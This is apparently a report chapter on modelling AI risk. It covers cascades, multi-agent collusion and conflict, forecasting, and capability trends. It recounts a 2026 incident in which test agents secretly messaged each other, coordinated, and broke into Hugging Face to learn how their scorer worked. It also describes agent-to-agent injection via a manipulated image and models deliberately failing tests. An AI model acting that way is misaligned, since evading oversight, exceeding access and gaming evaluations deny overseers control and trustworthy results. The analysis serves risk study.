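In a cascade, one component's failure causes others. Suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average. The first causes R, those cause R² between them, and so on, so the expected total, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), for R below 1.

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 20 when R is 0.95, so a change in R that would be hard to detect in a test can double the damage. When R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade may continue until somebody stops it or nothing is left to fail.

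We can think of R as the number of components that depend on a failed one, multiplied by the chance that the failure spreads to each. With nine dependents and a 10% chance, R is 0.9. Halving either number reduces R to 0.45 and the expected total number of failures from 10 to about 1.8. A defender can therefore cut connections or make each component harder to infect, whichever takes fewer resources.

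Cascades vary widely in length around the average. If the further failures occur independently, even at R = 0.9 about 41% of first failures cause no others, and a few very long cascades account for much of the average. Someone who had seen five or six contained incidents might easily conclude that R was low.

Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on how errors build up. They had the AI model GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, in a different style each time, such as for teenagers or as humour. After each rewrite, they tested how well GPT-3.5 could answer ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A loss of around 6% per rewrite would produce this fall, and an evaluator who tested only one rewrite might find such a loss acceptable. The experiment probably overstates the problem for today's AI models, which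 are far more capable than GPT-3.5. A humorous rewrite may also leave out a fact without getting it wrong.

Deliberate attacks can spread faster. In a 2024 study described by Hammond and colleagues, Gu and colleagues simulated networks of up to a million AI agents and found that one manipulated image could pass harmful instructions from agent to agent through their routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach agents across the network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would reach a million. In the terms used above, R was greater than 1. The study shows that such a cascade is possible, but not how likely it is in real use, where agents have different patterns of contact and people may notice and intervene.

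### Agents that coordinate, collude or compete

AI agents can also cause harm together when none of them has failed. Hammond and colleagues classify these cases by what the agents are trying to achieve. In miscoordination, the agents have the same goal but their plans clash, as when two self-driving cars built to avoid crashes follow different rules about who gives way. In conflict, the agents' goals differ. Even if each agent serves its owner faithfully, two owners who want the same thing for themselves can end up in a damaging contest. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between pricing agents that should be competing, or between an agent and the AI model that is supposed to supervise it.

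Tests of single agents are a poor guide to any of these risks. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), who had populations of agents play a repeated game in which each agent could help others at a cost to itself. Successful strategies passed to the next generation. Agents running on Claude cooperated 80–90% of the time throughout. Those on GPT-4 started at about 70% and declined, and those on Gemini often fell below 60%. The three AI models had similar abilities, so a capability evaluation would not have predicted the difference. But the results come from five runs of one game with AI models that are now old, so they don't show how the companies' current products compare.

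Competition can also teach agents new skills. In a 2019 experiment by Baker and colleagues, agents that played hide-and-seek against each other learned to use objects as tools and to coordinate. An evaluator who had tested them before the games would have underestimated what they could do afterwards.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. It ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one off the internet and isolated from the others.

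The agents all used an internal service that supplied them with software, and some discovered they could use it to leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI testing organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

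The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to collect information for the rest. As a result, the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone.

A risk model that treated the agents as isolated would have missed most of this. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way onto the internet. The chance that at least one gets out is 63%, and if the agents are isolated, the expected number is one. If the first to succeed can tell the others how, all 1,000 get out whenever one does, and the expected number rises to 632. The modeller would also have underestimated the hazard by measuring only what a single agent could do, because a group that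 pooled its discoveries could do more.

Some of the connections were between agents running at different times. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began leaving each other notes in May, during training. The company took the service offline on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages. These agents had been trained while the earlier message board was in use, so they may have learned to leave messages then. A map of the connections between agents running on 8 July would not have shown this possible influence.

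Other connections were between companies. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered this four days later, when the two companies compared their findings and saw they were looking at the same stolen credentials. The agents had also used accounts and applications on other firms' services along the way.

The counts are approximate. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI tools, which it described as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could also redact the published report, although METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

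### Was it just poor security?

Basic security failures explain much of the case. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login to the shared service. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring alarm to agents that were using the service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of missed or neglected signal as a main finding of the company's report. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security firm LangGuard AI, told The Stack that some of the agents' access was "entirely unnecessary". In an interview with Scientific American, the computer scientist Alan Woodward rejected the idea that an agent had run amok. If OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, the attack would have failed whatever they were trying to do, and preventing it would not have required a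 theory of how agents behave in groups.

A United Nations expert panel partly agreed. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), it said the immediate lesson was that cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI also came to see the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend.

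Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack that nobody had assigned. If the cause was mainly a badly built test environment, other developers can avoid the same problem with familiar precautions. But if training produced the behaviour, it could reappear wherever similar agents share a service.

OpenAI's later tests give some support to the more reassuring view. The company found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. In the invented example above, a hundredfold reduction would cut the chance of a mass escape from 63% to about 1%. But the finding is the company's own, and since all the agents would depend on the same instructions, anything that weakened those instructions would affect every agent at once.

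The panel's full brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out in September 2026 as an unedited advance version. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control might be or how soon it might happen. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel identified simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Four independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in 10,000 times. OpenAI's safeguards were less independent, because detection and response were both weakened by the same problem: the leaders responsible for them did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

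According to Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, three conditions together could lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a misaligned goal, it is able to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. These conditions resemble the three probabilities that Wisakanto and colleagues multiply, but they are not independent. The panel found that greater capability can help a misaligned agent find loopholes and conceal its actions. A more capable agent is therefore more likely to find an environment that allows it to act, and a modeller who treats the conditions as unrelated will underestimate the risk.

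The panel noted that such failures can spread from one company or country to another, and that each sees too few incidents to recognise every new pattern. In a small example of this, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence for four days.

### Network models

A network model represents components as points and their dependence on each other as arrows. Its main advantage over the R formula is that it shows which components matter. Suppose a hosting service has 100 customers, and its failure would bring down each of them with 90% probability, while a customer's failure affects nobody else. Averaged over all 101 components, a failure directly causes 90/101, or about 0.89, others, and the formula gives an expected total of about nine failures. But a cascade that starts at a customer ends there, while one that starts at the hosting service causes about 91 failures, including its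 own, so the true average over all starting points is 1.9. The formula is wrong here because it assumes that every failure is equally able to spread. A regulator who used it would miss that nearly all the danger comes from one company.

Economists have long used such models to study how one bank's collapse can cause others. A bank that cannot repay its debts leaves its lenders with losses, and any lender whose losses exceed its own capital fails as well. When the losses are small, having many connections between banks can help, because each lender absorbs only a part. If ten lenders share a £10 million loss equally, for example, each loses £1 million. This benefit does not carry over well to AI, because when a flawed update goes to ten customers, each of them receives the whole flaw.

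The data are also harder to obtain. Banks keep accounts of what they owe each other, but a company may not know which AI model runs inside the software it buys, or which hosting service that model uses. A network modeller needs to know these connections and how often failures spread along each one. Hammond and colleagues suggest tracking how often AI systems interact with each other and which ones are becoming central, but they present this as a direction for research. Jackson and colleagues judge that current methods cannot handle the number of interacting variables that AI risk involves. Official interest is growing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a section on monitoring the AI ecosystem and makes "multi-agent stability" one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

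### Agent-based simulation

In an agent-based simulation, the modeller gives each agent rules for how to behave, lets the agents interact, and observes what the group does. The agents can copy each other, respond to a defender's moves and change partners, whereas a network model usually fixes the connections in advance. Modellers can therefore study arms races and other feedback loops, which Bayesian networks handle badly. Simulation is also more practical than testing every combination of agents, since 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs, before counting larger groups.

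The modeller can write simple rules for the agents or use real AI models. Simple rules are cheap but may leave out the behaviour that matters. A modeller writing rules for OpenAI's agents in June 2026 would probably not have included one for an agent risking its own task to help the group. Real AI models might produce such behaviour unprompted, but Hammond and colleagues expect that simulating a large population of the most advanced ones would cost too much. They suggest training smaller AI models to imitate the larger ones within a narrow field. Analysis is also expensive, and METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to investigate one week's activity.

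Modellers also need evidence about how real agents behave, who they deal with and what they can reach, plus separate evidence to check the simulation's results against. So far researchers have tested the method on AI mostly in games and artificial networks like those of Vallinder and Hughes or Gu and colleagues. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. The records from July 2026 could support one such study. However, more agents appeared on the message board partly because OpenAI kept launching new ones, so a modeller who attributed all the growth to contagion would overestimate R.

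### Control-structure analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed with colleagues, starts from the idea that an accident can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. The shared service at OpenAI is an example. METR understood that its makers had not designed it to keep users from communicating, and the first message board, in May, did not depend on any flaw in the service.

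The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and then draws the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it never comes, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst asks why a controller might make that mistake.

We can apply this to OpenAI's test. Staff could stop the test, and they relied on monitoring alerts for information. They didn't give the instruction to stop on 27 June, and they gave the instruction to resume too early on 7 July. A likely reason for the second mistake is that the decision-makers didn't know that agents were communicating or what this made possible. The remedy would be to send that information to somebody with the authority to stop the test. This is easy to see afterwards, and an analyst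 might not have found it in June.

STPA requires no failure rates, which is a considerable advantage for AI. But it does require accurate knowledge of how a company makes decisions, which perhaps only people inside the company have. An analyst who studies several companies needs all of them to cooperate, and may find that nobody controls the connections between them. STPA also produces no probabilities, so analysts can use it to find a missing alarm but not to judge whether the alarm is worth its cost. Touzet and colleagues propose a way to adapt the method to advanced AI but do not test whether it works. A fair test would be to give analysts only the documents that OpenAI had before the incident and see whether they identify the missing information.

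## Can a risk model be trusted before the harm has happened?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so we cannot check a model of one against past cases, as insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that we cannot show a risk model is accurate without comparing it with outcomes, yet these models are meant to prevent those outcomes. Near misses might serve as substitutes, but records of them are poor.

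Years without a catastrophe are also evidence that the risk is low, but weaker evidence than they may seem. Suppose catastrophes occur independently at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then e⁻ʳⁿ. If none occur, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made that outcome less than 5% likely. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this rules out rates above about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above about one a year. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000 years, we would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, with the risk constant throughout. AI systems change so quickly that even last year's record may be little help in predicting next year's risk.

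A few years without a catastrophe also provide little evidence about which risk model is right. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and we think each is equally likely to be right. After three years without a catastrophe, the chance that the first is right falls from 50% to 49.3%.

For smaller harms, we can gather experience faster by watching many places at once. If 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system for three years without a serious failure, that is 3,000 hospital-years, enough to support a claim that serious failures happen less than once per 1,000 hospital-years. But this works only if the hospitals fail independently. If they all rely on the same AI model, we have only about three years of evidence about a fault that would hit all of them.

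### Partial tests

Modellers can still test parts of a risk model. One way is backtesting, in which they apply the model to a past period and compare its results with what happened. In the invented ransomware example, AI raised successful attacks from 20 a year to 81. Chance would usually move the higher figure by only about nine in either direction, so a complete count for a single year would show which figure was closer. But if only a quarter of the victims came forward, the authorities would count about 20, which is what the model predicts without AI. A model that does well on ordinary ransomware may also do badly on an attack that shuts down a country's power grid, because the attackers and defences are different.

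Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see how much the result moves. In the same example, the expected damage with AI was $97.2m a year. If the chance of success at the last step ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected damage ranges from $32.4m to $162m. If the cost of each successful attack ranges from $1.1m to $1.3m, the expected damage ranges only from $89.1m to $105.3m. The modeller should therefore spend any research money on the last step. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. Both checks take little effort, but neither compares the risk model with anything outside it, so a model that left out the attackers' favourite route could still pass.

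Modellers can also keep a register of their assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident they are in it. SaferAI's cyber risk models, for instance, assume that defenders do not improve their protection in response to AI. If a new defence became common, modellers could use the register to find which estimates to revise. This helps them notice when a risk model has become wrong, though it doesn't show that the model was ever right. Outside modellers may never see some of the evidence they need, such as developers' logs of how criminals use their AI models, which would be among the best evidence available.

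### Comparing several risk models

Risk models that disagree about total damage can still rank safeguards in the same order. Suppose one team thinks there are 100 ransomware gangs and estimates $20m of damage a year, while another thinks there are 1,000 and estimates $200m. Both find that offline backups would halve the damage and that better email filters would cut it by a fifth. The number of gangs multiplies the damage by the same amount with or without a safeguard, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the teams can agree on backups without agreeing on how many gangs there are.

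The two teams may disagree about whether the backups are worth buying. If backups cost $30m a year, the first team would estimate a saving of $10m and advise against them, while the second would estimate a saving of $100m and recommend them.

The ranking can also change if the teams disagree about how the harm happens. Backups help a victim whose files are encrypted, but not one whose stolen data criminals threaten to publish. A team that expects mostly the second kind of extortion might put the email filters first. Agreement is therefore more reassuring when the teams made different assumptions about the attack. If they used the same benchmark, consulted the same experts and left out the same scenarios, they could easily agree and both be wrong.

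Weather forecasters combine several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well in the past. AI risk models have no such track record for catastrophes, so modellers would have to weight them equally or rely on judgement.

### Testing one step in a laboratory

Experiments can test a single step of a scenario directly. The largest one published in biology so far is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether AI can help untrained people do difficult laboratory work, as many biological weapons scenarios assume.

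The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. Participants had the equipment and materials but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

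The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

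The interval is so wide because very few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So it gives some evidence against a very large effect but cannot rule out a moderate one.

Other results suggest that AI did help. People with AI did better in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without it. They also got further through the procedures. Of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the people with AI. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing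 how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The details are useful for building risk models. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. The trial also corrected the researchers' baseline assumptions about how hard each task was. They had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder than they had expected.

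A modeller who had assumed that AI triples a novice's chance of completing this work should lower that estimate, at least for the AI models of mid-2025. Developers have since released much more capable models. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It provides little evidence about people who already have some training, whom AI might help more because they can recognise its mistakes. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case.

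### The record of expert forecasts

Most risk models depend on experts' estimates, so it matters how accurate those estimates have been. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to forecast the results of the biology trial: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so this order may be partly luck, but specialist knowledge did not guarantee a good estimate.

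Forecasters have made the opposite mistake with AI's test scores, underestimating how quickly they would rise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress and other matters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

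A later panel also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A reader of the institute's article calculated that earlier AI models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

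Forecasters therefore underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. A third study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, brings the two errors together. In it, 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

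The biology trial began two months later. Participants could use AI models including o3, but the trial found no clear effect on how many of them finished. When the institute then surveyed the 77 forecasters, their median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%, although the condition that was supposed to raise it to 1.5% had already been met. The panels and questions were not identical, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest that experts' estimates of the risk if AI gained an ability may differ from the estimates they give once AI has it.

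SaferAI's method asks experts the same kind of question, but it avoids one of the two errors. The experts assume a given benchmark score, so they do not have to predict when AI will reach it. They can still make the other error, because they have to judge what the score means for a real attack.

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, so modellers should probably start from trends when they predict benchmark scores. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend either. Choosing the best short-term forecasters doesn't seem to help with the largest risks, because forecasters' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views on long-term catastrophes.

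Experiments change forecasters' estimates, but only a little. After learning the result of the biology trial, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the probability of a major outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change seems reasonable, since the trial tested one step, with one kind of attacker.

### Objections to putting numbers on AI risk

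Critics of quantified risk argue that numbers look more exact than they are. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) draw on critiques by Cox (2008) and by Aven and Reniers (2013) to warn that scores can hide uncertainty, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to divide up money. They add that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as an estimate. Several of their co-authors build AI risk models themselves, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

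Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that one means 1% and the other 30%. This is a good reason for specialists to use numbers among themselves, but it is less convincing once a figure reaches a minister or a newspaper, which may repeat the average and drop the range. The ranges can also be too narrow. In the cyber study, the simulated experts' estimates showed less uncertainty than the human experts' estimates, particularly for the most capable AI models, where there was least evidence.

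Adding detail does not necessarily make a risk model more trustworthy. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues doubted that complicated risk models are worthwhile when there is so little data, because someone has to guess a number for each extra factor.

Missing scenarios are a harder problem. For common harms, modellers can at least estimate how much they have missed. If investigators look at 50 new ransomware attacks and five fit none of the existing scenarios, roughly a tenth of attacks fall outside the risk model. For catastrophes, there are no new cases to look at, and Jackson and colleagues found no objective standard for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

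A benchmark can't distinguish between AI models that solve all of its tasks. They get the same score, so a risk model that relies on the score will assign them the same risk, even if one is far more capable. Evaluators can write harder tasks or use open-ended exercises, such as the simulated networks in which the UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability, but experts then have to estimate again what each score means.

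AI models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The invented regulator from the earlier example starts from a 20% chance that a new AI model gives criminals serious help, and uses a hacking test that 80% of such models and 30% of others pass. If the new model fails the test, the chance falls to about 7%. But if half of the dangerous models that could pass recognise the test and fail on purpose, a failure lowers the chance only to about 18%. Failing then gives almost no reassurance, though passing is still a warning. More realistic tests would help, as would comparing the results with how people use the AI model after release.

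An AI model used to estimate AI risk may have a blind spot about systems like itself. If so, its estimates will have the same blind spot, even when it is asked to play five different experts. Jackson and colleagues call this circularity, and they also worry that more capable AI models might bias their answers strategically.

The main reply is that human experts are scarce and AI forecasters are improving. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that superforecasters still beat the leading AI models at predicting real-world events, but only modestly. By mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted that AI would match them in about six months. Even if it does, skill at predicting ordinary events may not carry over to estimating the chance that an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack, where nobody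 can score the answers. A sensible compromise is to use AI models from several developers, have human experts answer a sample of the same questions, and distrust the AI estimates where the two differ.

### What weak estimates can support

How much these problems matter depends on the decision. To rank safeguards, a modeller only needs to know which one reduces the risk most, and errors that affect all of them equally cancel out. Choosing which step to study next is similar. A lower bound or a rough direction may be enough for either decision, and a mistake usually means spending money on the second-best option.

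Certifying that an AI system is safe requires much more, because the regulator needs confidence that the risk is below some limit. Missing scenarios, tests that AI models deliberately fail and experts who underestimate progress all lower the risk estimate, which could lead the regulator to approve a dangerous system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore asks developers to leave a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this margin should allow for later improvements in the AI model, weak testing and safeguards that people get around.

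The right size for the margin is hard to determine. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year and the best estimate is 0.01%, which leaves a tenfold margin. When Parry and colleagues first asked their forecasters about a major outbreak in 2028, a quarter of them answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, a difference of at least 200 times. The range narrowed after the forecasters had seen the trial's results and each other's answers, but nobody yet knows whether it narrowed towards the truth.

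## What signs could give early warning?

An early warning sign is something people can observe while there is still time to prevent or limit harm. For AI, the main candidates are capability trends, capability thresholds, patterns of use, and incidents or near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). A trend can point to a danger before any AI system poses it, while an incident means something has already gone wrong. Earlier signs are generally less reliable because more still has to happen before the harm occurs.

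### How much time a warning gives

If a capability doubles at regular intervals, the lead time of a warning is

lead time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / warning level)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two levels. Suppose an AI model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 hours, and a regulator issues a warning when models reach four hours. Four is a quarter of 16, so two doublings remain. The warning comes eight months ahead if capability doubles every four months, but only six months ahead if it doubles every three. A response that takes seven months would be ready in time only in the first case.

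A test that understates capability by half delays the warning by one doubling time. When the test shows four hours, the model can already manage eight, and a response that takes seven months comes too late in both cases. The table also includes two longer doubling times, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated for hacking tasks in November 2025 and February 2026.

| Capability doubles every | Lead time, accurate test | Lead time, test showing half the true level |
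|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 4.7 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Testing uses up some of this time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can come well after that.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but capability rises in jumps as developers release new models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two successive OpenAI models on tests of finding unknown flaws in real systems. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. If a regulator had set the warning level at 30% of the easy challenges and the dangerous level at 60%, one release would have crossed both, leaving no lead time. Testing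 unfinished versions would help, though only a developer can easily do this.

Some defenders have more time than the formula suggests. Criminals who cannot get what they want from a leading company's AI model may have to wait until anyone can download and modify a comparable one. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), put this delay at four to six months, based on AISI's reporting. He expected downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Testing the leading models can therefore warn of what less well-connected attackers will have later, but not of what a state or the developer's own agents might do now.

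### Capability trends

Developers see a trend first because they test AI models before anyone else can use them. Outside evaluators with early access see it next, and everyone else has to wait for published results.

The best-known trend is the growth of METR's "time horizon", an estimate of the length of software task that an AI model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people, so the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

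AISI produces a similar estimate for hacking, using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. By May, it had tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

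A government warned in November 2025, with two doublings left, would have expected the danger in about March 2027. The February estimate puts the date around the end of August 2026 instead. The revision doesn't seem to depend on one unusual model, since leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and human experts had made few timed attempts at them.

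A shortage of long tasks is also why METR's measure reached its ceiling. For each AI model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, then finds the length at which the chance is 50%. To estimate that length precisely, METR needs many tasks that the model often fails, but by early 2026 the best models were solving most of its tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, the lead time is uncertain by more than 14 months.

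In May 2026, METR added a notice that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, argues that METR's method almost guarantees that a new model will continue the trend if it solves one more task. AISI also lacked tasks that were hard enough. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks every time, even though AISI had limited how much text the model could process. Without that limit, AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

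METR has since added harder tests, and it published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But changing the tasks makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it recalculated the time horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

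Harder tests can also become obsolete almost immediately, and they give little warning when models go from never passing to always passing. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

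Once the success rate reaches 100%, cost may be more informative because it can keep changing. According to Help Net Security, a typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower price, an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about two and a half times as many attempts.

The models had some advantages a real attacker would lack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But larger budgets or human help could have improved the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own,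 but he did not treat the test as proof that they could reliably break into any well-protected one.

### Do the trends overstate the danger?

Capability trends come mostly from tasks that a computer can mark, but much real work can't be marked that way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI does inside companies, and that the gap is growing. Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* give his argument some support. In October 2026, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's measure had already reached its ceiling of 16 hours in May, which is at least four times the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed about half the time.

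This comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. If it is about right, and capability doubles every four months, a regulator who used METR's tasks to predict when AI will automate research would raise the alarm at least eight months early. METR's November results also suggest that some abilities lag behind others. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

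This objection is weaker for hacking, where an attempt usually either works or fails and a computer can check which. Real attacks differ from the tests mainly because they face defenders, and evaluators can add defenders to the tests. OpenAI's figures were also rising quickly, from a 23% success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Even if the figures overstated what the models could do, the improvement could still be real and rapid.

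Outsiders also have little evidence about unreleased AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR investigation in which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. If that applied to a dangerous capability, an eight-month lead time would shrink to four months. But Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors, so few people can judge how strong the conclusion is. METR had this access only because Anthropic allowed it.

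### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold links a trend in capabilities to a decision by setting in advance the level that triggers a response. The developer usually runs the tests and decides whether its AI model has crossed the threshold. The public often learns of that decision when the model is released.

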